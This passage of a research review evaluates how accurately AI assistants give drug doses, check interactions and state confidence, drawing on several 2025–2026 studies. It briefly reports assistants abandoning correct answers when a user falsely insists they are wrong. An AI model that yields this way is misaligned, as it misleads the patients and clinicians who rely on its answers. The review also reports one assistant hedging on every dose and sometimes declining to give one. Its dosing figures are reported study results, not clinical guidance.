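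Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026), in *User Beware*, put three such cases to six assistants. The first patient was a 25-year-old woman who had stopped producing urine and needed the antibiotic cefepime. The second, an 11-year-old boy on continuous blood filtration, needed the same drug. The third, a two-year-old girl on unusually intensive filtration, needed another antibiotic, meropenem. The prompts gave each patient's weight and the exact drug concentration to aim for, so they read more like a specialist's questions than a parent's.

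Six investigators, mostly using free versions, each entered all three cases between July and September 2025, which gave 18 responses per assistant. The team had agreed on reference doses beforehand, based on the research literature and its own clinical experience. An answer agreed fully with the reference if it had the same dose, interval and infusion time, and partially if it had the same daily total on a different schedule. The team also compared the answers with Lexicomp, a drug reference that many hospitals use.

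| Assistant | Agreement with the literature | Agreement with Lexicomp | Average variation in daily dose when asked again | Responses acknowledging uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94.3% | 72.3% | 50% | 9 of 18 |
| Claude | 69.3% | 27.7% | 108% | 18 of 18 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 69.3% | 69.3% | 126% | 1 of 18 |
| Perplexity | 69.3% | 63.7% | 263% | 6 of 18 |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 41.7% | 469% | 0 of 18 |
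| Google Gemini | 27.9% | 5.7% | 248% | 6 of 18 |

The variation column shows how far the highest daily dose exceeded the lowest in a further test, where each investigator gave one assistant the same prompts three times. ChatGPT's 469% means that its highest dose was on average almost six times its lowest. The largest variation in any single case, across all the assistants, was 1,000%, meaning the highest dose was eleven times the lowest. Claude's figure excludes the times it declined to recommend a dose.

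The assistants acknowledged uncertainty in 40 of 108 responses (37%). How often they did so had little relation to how often they were right. Claude, Copilot and Perplexity agreed with the literature equally often, but Claude acknowledged uncertainty in every response, Perplexity in a third and Copilot in only one. Gemini acknowledged uncertainty as often as Perplexity but agreed with the literature less than half as often.

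Claude always hedged, so a doctor could not use its hedges to tell which of its doses to distrust. OpenEvidence hedged in nine of its 18 responses, and its hedges would be useful if those nine contained its few departures from the literature. A comparison between assistants can't show whether they did, and with so few errors, 18 responses would hardly be enough to tell.

Claude's doses agreed with the literature 69.3% of the time, but the same doses agreed with Lexicomp 27.7% of the time. Any single accuracy figure for patients like these therefore depends partly on which reference the doses are checked against.

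Other errors were mistakes by any standard. In one response about the two-year-old, who weighed 10 kg, Claude correctly scaled the machine's flow to her body size. It then recommended 320–400 mg of meropenem a day, where the literature supports 800–1,200 mg. It also converted its dose to 13–17 mg per kilogram per hour, when the correct figure is 1.3–1.7. Following the daily figure would give the girl at most half of the reference dose, while following the hourly figure would give her 3,120–4,080 mg a day, more than two and a half times the top of the reference range. Hambrick and colleagues warn that equations make such an answer look convincing to anyone who doesn't check them.

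Copilot twice recommended 4,000–6,000 mg of cefepime a day for a patient who was producing no urine, and too much cefepime can poison the nervous system. 98% of the responses recommended measuring the drug's level in the patient's blood, which would reveal a wrong dose, but only after the patient had received some of it.

The study's three cases are too few to rank assistants reliably, and developers have replaced most of the models since 2025. The variation between repeated answers is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on which reference is right. If an assistant gives two daily doses that differ sixfold for the same patient, at least one is a poor recommendation.

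### A medical assistant with real sources

OpenEvidence, a search and decision tool for clinicians, did best in the kidney study. All 18 of its responses cited sources, which were real and suited to the patient's age and condition. A tool can still misreport a real source. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study by Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues in which OpenEvidence recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart medication and, when asked about managing a miscarriage, summarised research that did not apply.

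WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a librarians' note on the same study, singles out the errors in summarising sources as a problem that earlier research had largely overlooked. The examples show how OpenEvidence can fail but don't measure how often it does, so they are compatible with its 94% agreement in the kidney study. Even a low error rate would matter for such a widely used tool. According to the School of Pharmacy's account, the company claims that almost two-thirds of US physicians actively use it.

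### Missed errors and false alarms in prescriptions

Assistants can also check a dose that someone else has chosen. They can miss an error or raise a false alarm, and their usefulness depends on the balance between the two.

Abu-Farha, Abuzaid and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models*, tested four assistants in August 2025 on 60 invented prescriptions for children. Half were correct. Of the 30 errors, 12 were wrong doses, 8 were wrong dosing frequencies and 10 were wrong drugs. An assistant got credit only if it identified the actual error.

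In English, Copilot missed 1 of the 30 errors and raised false alarms about 7 of the 30 correct prescriptions. GPT-5 missed 3 errors and raised 8 false alarms. GPT-4o missed 8 errors but raised only 6 false alarms, while Gemini 2.5 Flash raised 11. GPT-5 did worse in Arabic, missing 5 errors and raising 10 false alarms. Each case gave complete information and contained at most one error, which made the task easier than it would be in a real clinic. The false alarms are also a reason for caution about the good detection rates, because a checker that objects to many prescriptions will find more of the bad ones.

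*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) used real patient records to compare a language-model system with a clinician's judgement of 277 patients. The system flagged all 206 patients who had a significant prescribing problem and 12 of the 71 who had none. It described the problem fully correctly in only 121 of the 206 cases. In the other 85, its description was only partly right, so a doctor who read only the alert would have known that something was wrong but could have fixed the wrong thing.

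Only 12 of the system's 218 alerts were false, largely because three-quarters of the patients did have a problem. That share is probably much lower among the general public. If 100 people in a group of 1,000 had a problem and the system performed equally well, it would flag all 100 and about 152 of the other 900, so six in ten alerts would be false. People who get a false alarm may stop taking a drug they need.

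### Interactions and their severity

An assistant can also recognise that two drugs interact but misjudge how serious the interaction is. Lexicomp and UpToDate, another clinical reference, grade interactions by letter. Grade A means there is no known interaction, B means no action is needed, C means the doctor should monitor the patient, D means the doctor should consider changing the treatment, and X means the patient should not take the drugs together.

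Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, wrote 750 test scenarios, each reviewed by three pharmacists. They tested GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma-27B and LLaMA3-70B, all small or old by late 2026. The models were right 82–87% of the time when asked which of two drugs interacted with a third, and 69–80% of the time when asked to find the one interacting pair in a list of four to six drugs. For pairs with an X grade, the results section implies that the models missed 20–26%, but the discussion gives 24–30%.

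Every list contained an interacting pair, so the task could not measure how often a model would wrongly flag a harmless list. Many adults take four to six medicines, and some of their lists will contain no serious interaction.

The models did worst at judging how severe a drug interaction was. Blotske and colleagues showed them a pair of drugs with a severity grade, which was correct half the time, and asked whether the grade was right. The models accepted only 38–62% of the correct grades, when random guessing would accept 50%. They could often tell which drugs interacted but were much less reliable on whether the patient needed monitoring or had to avoid the combination.

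Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RxSafeBench*, report worse results for missed interactions. Each of 1,380 simulated consultations ended with a choice of three drugs. One was irrelevant to the complaint, one would treat it but interacted with something mentioned in the conversation, and one would treat it safely. The eight models chose the safe drug 28.2% of the time on average, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, at 38.1%.

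A score below chance suggests that the models favored a wrong option, probably the drug that suits the complaint. They may have matched drug to symptom and overlooked the interaction. The test's design may also have lowered the score. Language models wrote the consultations, and GPT-4 chose which ones to keep. The "safe" option could be any drug listed for the condition without that interaction, even if few doctors would prescribe it first. The pharmacist-reviewed scenarios are therefore better evidence of how often models miss interactions.

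Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) found the opposite tendency in a Turkish hospital study, *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*. In September 2025, they gave ChatGPT-5 the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients and asked it to report only interactions graded D or X. It produced 726 alerts, about seven per patient.

UpToDate listed no interaction for 349 (48%) of the 726 drug combinations that ChatGPT-5 graded D or X. It graded another 297 (41%) B or C, so ChatGPT-5 had exaggerated their severity. UpToDate also gave a D or an X to only 80 (11%), and the two disagreed on the grade for 27 of these. In 9 of those 27 cases, ChatGPT-5 gave a D to a combination that UpToDate says to avoid.

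Despite all its warnings, ChatGPT-5 left out 25 interactions that UpToDate graded D and reported 59. Some of those omissions may be errors in rating severity, since the prompt told the model not to mention interactions it rated as moderate.

UpToDate can be wrong, and some of the 349 extra alerts may describe real risks that it doesn't list. But a doctor would have to read nine alerts to find one that UpToDate rates as serious, and busy staff tend to dismiss warnings even when a much larger share of them are serious. A patient at home is even less likely to know which alerts are serious.

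Ceylan and colleagues also report a sensitivity of 69.8% and a specificity of 52.4%. These figures measure only whether ChatGPT-5 and UpToDate chose the same letter, D or X, not whether the model could tell if an interaction existed. The patient-level figures are hard to reconcile, because the median patient had no UpToDate interaction, yet 84 of the 101 patients reportedly had at least one graded D or X. The alert counts are more useful than either set of figures.

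How much these errors matter depends partly on what people would use instead, and doctors also make mistakes with medicines. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* tested primary-care physicians and AMIE, Google's medical AI system, on a set of medication questions called RxQA. On the easier questions, the physicians got 67.4% right with the drug labels in front of them, and AMIE got 73.8% right with access to two drug references. For interactions, conventional checking software is a stronger alternative than a doctor's memory because, as Blotske and colleagues point out, it finds every interaction in its database. An assistant that looked up each pair of drugs in such a database would avoid most of the misses described here, provided it read the medication list correctly.

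### Cut-off values

None of these tests requires a model to state a cut-off value. Such answers are hard to score because many cut-offs have several correct values.

The cut-off for a D-dimer test, which helps doctors rule out a blood clot, depends on the patient's age and the laboratory's units. The usual cut-off is 500 micrograms per litre. For patients over 50 who are not at high risk of a clot, doctors often use the patient's age multiplied by ten instead, which gives 780 for someone aged 78. A result of 650 is then above the standard cut-off but below the one for that patient's age. Laboratories also report D-dimer on two scales, and the numbers on one are about half those on the other, so a cut-off of 500 on the first scale is about 250 on the second. Someone who types "my D-dimer is 400" into an assistant has not given enough information for a correct answer, because that result is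 reassuring on the first scale but a reason for further tests on the second.

Other cut-offs depend on sex. A haemoglobin level of 125 grams per litre counts as anaemia in a man, for whom the usual limit is 130, but not in a woman who isn't pregnant, for whom it is 120. An American laboratory would print the same result as 12.5, in grams per decilitre.

For some tests, the limit also varies between laboratories. Many laboratories set the upper limit for ALT, an enzyme that leaks into the blood when liver cells are damaged, at around 40 units per litre, but the limit varies with their equipment and reference populations. American liver specialists have recommended much lower limits, 29–33 for men and 19–25 for women. A woman with an ALT of 35 could therefore be within the range on her laboratory report but well above the specialists' limit. An assistant that gives her a single "normal range"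 may mislead her even if it quotes a legitimate source.

Guidelines change over time and differ between countries. In 2017 the main US guideline lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80, while Britain kept 140/90 for readings in a clinic. A model's training data includes text from before and after the change, and from both countries. The two blood pressure targets in Farrow and colleagues' example of a threshold error both appear in real guidance. The US target is 130/80, and the British target for adults under 80 who measure their blood pressure at home is 135/85. Whether either is an error depends on where the patient lives and how they took the reading.

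A fair test of cut-off values would state the patient's age and sex, the units, the laboratory's own range and the guideline to follow. Alternatively, it could leave some of these out and give the assistant credit for asking about them, much as DoseBench does with its AMBIGUOUS label. A 5% tolerance would be too loose, as it was for corrected sodium. It would accept a blood pressure target of 135 when the correct answer is 130, although a patient whose blood pressure averages 132 is above the correct target and below the accepted one.

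## Whether an assistant's stated confidence tracks its accuracy

To test whether an assistant states lower confidence when it is wrong, researchers ask a model to rate its confidence in each answer, usually as a percentage or a score out of ten. They then compare these ratings with whether the answers were correct. Most of these tests use exam or general knowledge questions, so they are indirect evidence about medication doses.

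### Ten answers about doses

Suppose an assistant answers ten questions about doses, states 90% confidence each time and gets seven right. The expected calibration error (ECE), the measure from DoseBench, averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy across confidence bands:

ECE = sum over all bands of (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

Here all ten answers fall into one band, so the ECE is (10 ÷ 10) × |0.90 − 0.70| = 0.20.

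The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = (pairs where the correct answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

Pairing each of the seven correct answers with each of the three incorrect ones gives 21 pairs. All 21 are ties, and each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 10.5 ÷ 21 = 0.5, no better than tossing a coin. An AUROC of 1 would mean that every correct answer had higher confidence than every incorrect one.

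Many studies also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. The table compares the assistant with two others that also get seven of the ten doses right.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
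| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 99% for the seven correct answers, 95% for the three incorrect ones | 0.28 | 1 | 0.27 |

The last assistant has the worst calibration but perfect discrimination. Someone who took its figures at face value would trust all ten answers, while software configured for its scale could catch the wrong ones by flagging every answer below 99%. Developers can correct the calibration by replacing each stated figure with the accuracy they observed at that figure on test questions. The same correction would turn the 90% assistant into the 70% one, which discriminates no better.

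### Medical exams and radiology reports

In medical tests, models' stated confidence has mostly been a poor guide to whether their answers were right. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 655 exam questions from five specialties, plus two rewordings of each. The models had to divide 100% confidence among the four options. Their confidence averaged 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. The widest gap was 5.9 points, for Llama-3-70B, while Qwen2-7B was two points more confident when it was wrong.

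Some of these models were badly calibrated. Google's Gemini was overconfident, averaging 86.5% confidence but getting 59.1% of the questions right, while GPT-4o was underconfident, averaging 63% confidence and getting 73.8% right. GPT-4o's confidence was also only about five points lower on wrong answers than on right ones, so it was little help in spotting errors.

Xu, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*, tested four assistants on 237 exam questions in March 2025 and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. The assistants were DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Sider Fusion, a browser tool that passes each question to one of several models. Depending on the assistant, 88–94% of the wrong answers had a confidence rating of 8 or higher.

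In Xu and colleagues' statistically significant results, right answers had high confidence ratings a little more often than wrong ones. This shows a slight match between confidence and accuracy, although Xu and colleagues treat it as evidence that the two did not match. Across the four assistants, only 28 of the 948 answers had a rating below 8, and 18 of those were wrong. A low rating was therefore a good reason to check an answer, but the other 206 wrong answers did not have one.

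In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) generated 2,000 questions that a patient might have about a radiology report, such as exactly where in the body a finding is. GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered each question twice, once with and once without details such as the patient's age and sex. Another model graded the 12,000 answers, and its grades agreed with those of a panel of radiologists on 90.5% of a sample of 1,200.

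The highest correlation between any model's confidence and its grades was 0.124, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The confidence ratings hardly varied. GPT-4o mini rated its confidence 9 out of 10 for 84% of its answers, and Grok 4 rated its confidence 10 for 69% of its answers. Of the 146 answers with clinically significant errors, 129 (88%) had a confidence rating of 8 or higher.

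Claude 3.5 Sonnet did somewhat better than the correlation suggests. The published rates imply that it rated only about 3% of its answers below 8, yet that group contained 10 of its 26 serious errors. It rated the other 16 at 8 or higher.

The best evidence on doses is still DoseBench, where the models' confidence ratings were only a little higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

### Newer models on general questions

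Developers have since replaced most of the models in these medical studies, and some newer ones do much better, at least outside medicine. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) reports results for 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions cover spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

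Someone who guessed every answer and honestly stated 25% confidence would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole confidence scale, and its answers were right more often at higher confidence. It was slightly underconfident on all four question types.

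Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models in the test. Its stated confidence was either about 25% or more than 80% for nearly every answer. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, and GPT-5 did better with its standard reasoning setting (0.117) than with its low one (0.141).

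These scores probably overstate how reliable the models' stated confidence is for doses. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a more accurate model can score better even if its confidence is no better calibrated. A quarter of the questions were also designed to be unknowable, and a model can learn to recognise such questions and state 25% confidence. But a question about a dose the model gets wrong looks just like one about a dose it gets right.

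### Ranges for numeric answers

An assistant can also express doubt about a number by giving a range, such as "25 to 35 ml per minute, 90% sure". If its 90% ranges are well calibrated, nine out of ten contain the reference value:

Coverage = ranges that contain the reference value ÷ all ranges

A model could reach 100% coverage by making every range enormous, so researchers also use a score that penalises width:

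Interval score = width of range + (2 ÷ α) × distance from the range to the reference value

The distance is zero if the value lies inside the range, and α is the share of misses that the stated confidence allows, which is 0.1 for a 90% range. Lower scores are better. For the man whose creatinine clearance was 30.28 ml per minute, a range of 28–32 scores 4. A range of 10–100 also contains the value, but it scores 90 because of its width and is too wide to guide a dose. A range of 55–65 looks precise but misses by 24.72, so it scores 10 + 20 × 24.72, or about 504.

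Models tend to give ranges that are too narrow for their stated confidence. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested models on estimation puzzles, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, with answers to the nearest power of ten. The 99% confidence ranges from small OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI models contained the answer only about 65% of the time. The requested confidence made almost no difference for GPT-4o-mini, whose ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when it was prompted for 90% confidence and 64% when prompted for 99%.

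Larger and newer models had the same problem in April 2026. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 figures that appeared in later news, such as the size of a year's silver shortage. The models could search older articles first. Their ranges contained the true value most often for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 79.1%, and least often for DeepSeek v3.2, at 61.5%. All the models gave wider ranges when their estimates were further off, so the ranges carried some information. In *CausalDS* (2026), a test of data analysis, the 95% ranges from 12 models contained the true value 39% of the time.

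Ranges for doses may contain the true value more often than ranges for forecasts, because recalling the limit on a label is easier than forecasting next year's silver market. In QuantSightBench, most models' ranges contained the true value over 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but under 65% of the time when it was above 100,000.

Developers can widen the ranges afterwards with a method called conformal prediction. Epstein and colleagues measured how far a model's ranges missed on a set of practice questions, then widened every new range by enough to reach the target. The 99% ranges then contained the correct answer about 99% of the time. The method guarantees this coverage only on average, and only if the new questions resemble the practice ones. For example, a correction based on questions about healthy adults would not guarantee coverage for questions about an infant on a paracetamol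 infusion.

An answer that accurately reflects a model's uncertainty may also be too vague to use. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) applied conformal prediction to multiple-choice questions, where it produces a set of options that should include the right one 90% of the time. In English, a Qwen model needed an average of 2.2 to 2.7 of the four options to reach that target. In Arabic, Jais, a model designed for the language, needed 3.6 to 3.8, so it ruled out almost nothing. A wide range for a dose is also risky, since a reader in pain may take the highest dose in it.

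### Token probability

A model generates its stated confidence as text, as it does its answer. Token probability comes from the calculation that produced the answer, and on exam questions it has been a better guide to errors. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared the two measures in nine models, using 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The researchers ran the main tests in May and June 2024. Each model chose an answer letter and stated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to that letter.

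Token probability had the higher AUROC in all nine models. The table shows four of them. Its last two columns give the share of wrong answers that a user would still accept if they trusted only answers above a cut-off. The researchers chose the best cut-off for each signal on the same questions, which makes both signals look a little better than they would on new ones.

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Wrong answers above cut-off, stated confidence | Wrong answers above cut-off, token probability |
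|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 26% | 13% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 51% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 72% | 10% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 52% | 12% |

With GPT-4o, 98% of the answers above the token-probability cut-off were right, compared with 66% of those below it. But token probabilities were overconfident too. The cut-off rounded to 100%, so even an answer at 97% fell in the less accurate group, which a user would not guess from the number.

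Users rarely see token probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini because their developers did not provide them at the time. Token probabilities are also harder to use for a dose than for a multiple-choice letter, because "1,000 mg", "1 g" and "two caplets" can all be the same answer, and the model divides its probability among them. Multiple-choice dosing questions avoid that problem, but the letter probabilities in DoseBench were still badly overconfident.

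Another difficulty is that models that reason at length have usually reached an answer before they write the final letter. The probability of that letter is therefore close to 100%, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

### Asking the same question again

Sample consistency needs no access to the model's internal figures. Anyone can open a new chat, ask again and see whether the number changes.

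In Xu and colleagues' nursing exam, each assistant answered every question in two separate chats, first giving only its choice and then also explaining each option. The table, calculated from the study's counts, shows how often the second answer was right.

| Assistant | Right when the two answers matched | Right when they differed | Wrong second answers that repeated the first |
|---|---|---|---|
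| DeepSeek V3 | 192 of 206 (93%) | 10 of 31 (32%) | 14 of 35 (40%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 187 of 202 (93%) | 18 of 35 (51%) | 15 of 32 (47%) |
| GPT-4o | 142 of 166 (86%) | 24 of 71 (34%) | 24 of 71 (34%) |
| Sider Fusion | 126 of 169 (75%) | 25 of 68 (37%) | 43 of 86 (50%) |

A changed answer was a strong sign of error, much more useful than the same assistants' confidence ratings. Some of the changes may be due to differences between the prompts, so repeating the same prompt might produce fewer.

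Two matching answers are weaker evidence that the answer is right. Between a third and a half of the wrong answers were the same both times, so asking twice would not have exposed them. The problem is worse when a model makes a mistake systematically, as GPT-5.6-terra often did in DoseBench. A model that has learned an outdated limit, or that always checks the daily total but not the single dose, will give the same wrong answer even if asked twenty times. Checking for consistency works best on errors that vary, such as the antibiotic doses in the kidney study, which differed severalfold when the question was repeated.

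Challenging an answer in the same chat is a worse way to check it. Xu and colleagues told the assistants that their answer was incorrect, whether or not it was, and asked them to try again, up to three times. GPT-4o corrected 18 wrong answers but changed 41 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 70% to 60%.

The confidence a model states later in a conversation may not reflect new evidence either. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that changes in stated confidence during its dialogues came mostly from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose confidence changed with the number of turns. The study also asked models whether their own answer was true and recorded the probability of the word "True". That probability did well at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, and it hardly moved when the user merely repeated the question or agreed.

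### Confidence and commitment

Stated confidence could be a poor guide to accuracy because it is a noisy estimate of whether the answer is correct, or because it measures something else. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether stated confidence mainly reflects the model's readiness to stand by its answer.

The experiments, published in June 2026, have two phases. In the first, the model answers a question and then rates its confidence, with no hint of the second phase. In the second, it sees its answer again and must either commit, which sends the answer to an imaginary user, or abstain, which replaces it with "I don't know". Each answer is also marked for correctness.

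Kumaran calculated how well the rating predicted each outcome and subtracted one AUROC from the other:

Gap = AUROC for the later decision − AUROC for correctness

The average gap between a rating's AUROC for the decision and its AUROC for correctness was 0.16, over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format that covered eight models. A rating with an AUROC of 0.76 for the decision and 0.60 for correctness, for example, would have a gap of that size. For token probability, the average gap was close to zero. The gaps were similar in size for models with and without reasoning.

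A rating that predicts a model's decision to abstain better than it predicts correctness may still measure only correctness. Suppose a model rates its answers by roughly estimating whether they are correct, and abstains whenever the rating is below 7. The rating would then predict abstention perfectly but correctness only roughly.

To separate these explanations, Kumaran took the four models that did not reason first and removed the part of their ratings that token probability could predict. If the remainder were noise, it should predict neither the decision nor correctness. It still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness (0.49). When Kumaran instead removed the part of token probability that stated confidence could predict, the remainder still predicted correctness (0.69).

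A weakness of this test is that the remainder would also predict the later decision under the simpler explanation if random noise in the rating carried over into that decision. Which explanation is correct hardly matters to a user, because under both, part of the rating relates to what the model will do next rather than to whether the dose is right.

Kumaran then recorded the internal activity of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, just after it had answered and before any mention of committing or abstaining. He trained one simple classifier on this activity to predict whether the model would commit to its answer or abstain, and another to predict whether the answer was correct. The AUROC was 0.94 for the decision and 0.66 for correctness. With activity recorded before the model answered, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information about the decision appeared along with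 the answer. The two classifiers relied on almost unrelated patterns of activity.

A last experiment tested whether the pattern linked to stated confidence influences the decision or merely accompanies it. Kumaran took the difference between the model's activity on high-confidence and low-confidence answers, removed the part shared with token probability, and added the rest to the model's activity during the second phase. Shifting this activity towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. The effect was smaller in the other direction, perhaps because the model already abstained on only about 15% of questions. He did not repeat this test in Gemma 3, where the patterns for stated confidence and token probability overlapped too much to separate.

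The questions came from collections of general knowledge and academic problems, so the gap between confidence and accuracy could be larger or smaller for doses. Stated confidence did carry some information about correctness, and every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones. But a rating of "9 out of 10" may reflect the model's willingness to give an answer more than the chance that the answer is right.

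### Making the wording match the uncertainty

Users mostly see words, and a model can be uncertain without any sign of it in the wording. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured this mismatch in 16 models. For each claim in an answer, they had another model rate how decisive the wording was, from 0 to 1. They then generated up to 20 further answers to the same question and calculated the share that agreed with the claim:

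Faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − share of repeated answers that agree|

Suppose a model gives the interval between doses as six hours in 12 of 20 repeats and four hours in the other 8. The claim "wait six hours" has an agreement of 0.6. If this flat wording counts as having a decisiveness of 1, the claim's faithfulness is 1 − |1 − 0.6| = 0.6. "Probably six hours", with a decisiveness of perhaps 0.7, would score 1 − |0.7 − 0.6| = 0.9.

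Liu and colleagues averaged the scores over all levels of agreement, so a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5. Without special instructions, none of the 16 models averaged above 0.54. They often expressed no doubt even when their repeated answers disagreed. Simply asking the models to express uncertainty helped, but the averages reached only 0.50–0.62 with the best of four such requests for each set of questions.

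The MetaFaith method uses one model to write better instructions for another. The most successful instructions describe the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and include examples of hedges. On a set of factual questions, they raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 0.60 to about 0.73, compared with the simple request. The largest improvement across all the tests was 61%, and accuracy stayed about the same.

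Liu and colleagues' comparison suggests that the hedges contributed at least as much as the description of self-awareness, which they consider crucial. Instructions with only the hedging part produced two-thirds of the total gain in GPT-4o-mini, raising its score to 0.69, and between half and three-quarters of the gain in the other three models they tested this way.

Faithful wording can still mislead, because the method compares an answer with the model's other answers, not with the facts. If the label specifies a six-hour interval but the model answers four hours in all 20 repeats, an unhedged "wait four hours" gets a perfect score. The measure also had little relation to ordinary calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Two methods designed to improve calibration sharply reduced faithfulness, in one case from 0.57 to 0.13. An assistant that gives doses would need both faithfulness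 and calibration, and a prompt that improves one may not improve the other.

Models can also be trained, rather than prompted, to state calibrated confidence. As early as 2022, researchers trained GPT-3 to express calibrated uncertainty in words, but later models without such training often remained overconfident. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt to train Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to state its sample consistency as its confidence. The experiment failed as originally planned and a later version worked, so the method is more a lead for further tests than an established one. Even if it succeeds in larger models, they would still state near 100% confidence in an error they always repeat, because sample consistency cannot reveal such errors.

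People seem to like wording that reflects a model's uncertainty. Human judges preferred answers written under MetaFaith instructions to those written under the simple request 83% of the time. The comparison did not test whether the wording helped the judges catch wrong answers.

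## What readers understand by hedges, probability words and exact figures

A well-calibrated assistant can still mislead, because it usually states its confidence in words that readers may interpret differently. Suppose the doses it describes as "probably" correct are right 70% of the time. A reader who takes "probably" to mean 95% will check too few of those doses, and one who takes it to mean 40% will reject too many. Testing the model without readers would not reveal either mistake.

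Drug leaflets had this problem long before AI assistants existed.

### "Common" and "rare" side effects

A 2009 European Commission guideline sets the words that manufacturers use for the frequency of side effects, and the European Medicines Agency uses the same scale in its template. The table compares the official meanings with laypeople's pooled estimates from *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021), a review of 33 studies.

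| Word | Official meaning | Average lay estimate | Lowest and highest individual estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 60% | 5% and 100% |
| Common | 1% to under 10% | 59% | 10% and 100% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to under 1% | 18% | 0% and 90% |
| Rare | 0.01% to under 0.1% | 10% | 0% and 80% |

Readers' average estimate for "rare" is at least 100 times the official meaning. If an assistant followed the official scale and described a dangerous interaction that harms 1 person in 2,000 as "rare", an average reader would expect it to harm 1 in 10. That reader might stop taking a drug they need.

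Randomised trials confirm that the words themselves raise the estimates. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten trials in which people read a short leaflet giving the frequency of a side effect in either words or numbers. Estimates were about 35 percentage points higher with the word "common" than with the equivalent number, and about 10 points higher with "rare". Two groups of British researchers ran all ten trials, and nearly all the scenarios were hypothetical, but actual patients made similar mistakes. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (2026) describes a study of 120 people taking statins, who on average put a "common" side effect at 34.2% and a "rare" one at 18.0%. With numbers, the averages were 8.1% and 2.1%.

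Giving readers numbers reduces the overestimate but doesn't eliminate it, since even 2.1% is more than 20 times the official maximum for "rare". In the trials that Büchter and colleagues reviewed, only 9–50% of people who had just read the correct figure could repeat it.

When people choose a word for a given number, they make a different kind of error. Cheung, Wee and Thumboo (2010), in *Risk communication in clinical trials*, had patients pick one of the five official words for each of several frequencies. For 1 in 200, which is officially "uncommon", 45% chose "common" and only 29% chose "uncommon". Someone who thought "common" meant 59% would be unlikely to use it for 1 in 200. People therefore don't seem to match each word to a fixed number, and an assistant could not solve the problem by switching to the average lay meanings.

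### Differences between readers

Readers differ as much over the hedging words assistants use as over those in leaflets. In Andreadis and colleagues' review, the average estimate was 70% for "probably", 84% for "very likely" and 18% for "unlikely", but individual estimates for both "probably" and "very likely" ranged from 20% to 100%. Readers can therefore disagree about whether "The limit is probably 3,000 mg" means the figure is almost certain or unlikely to be right.

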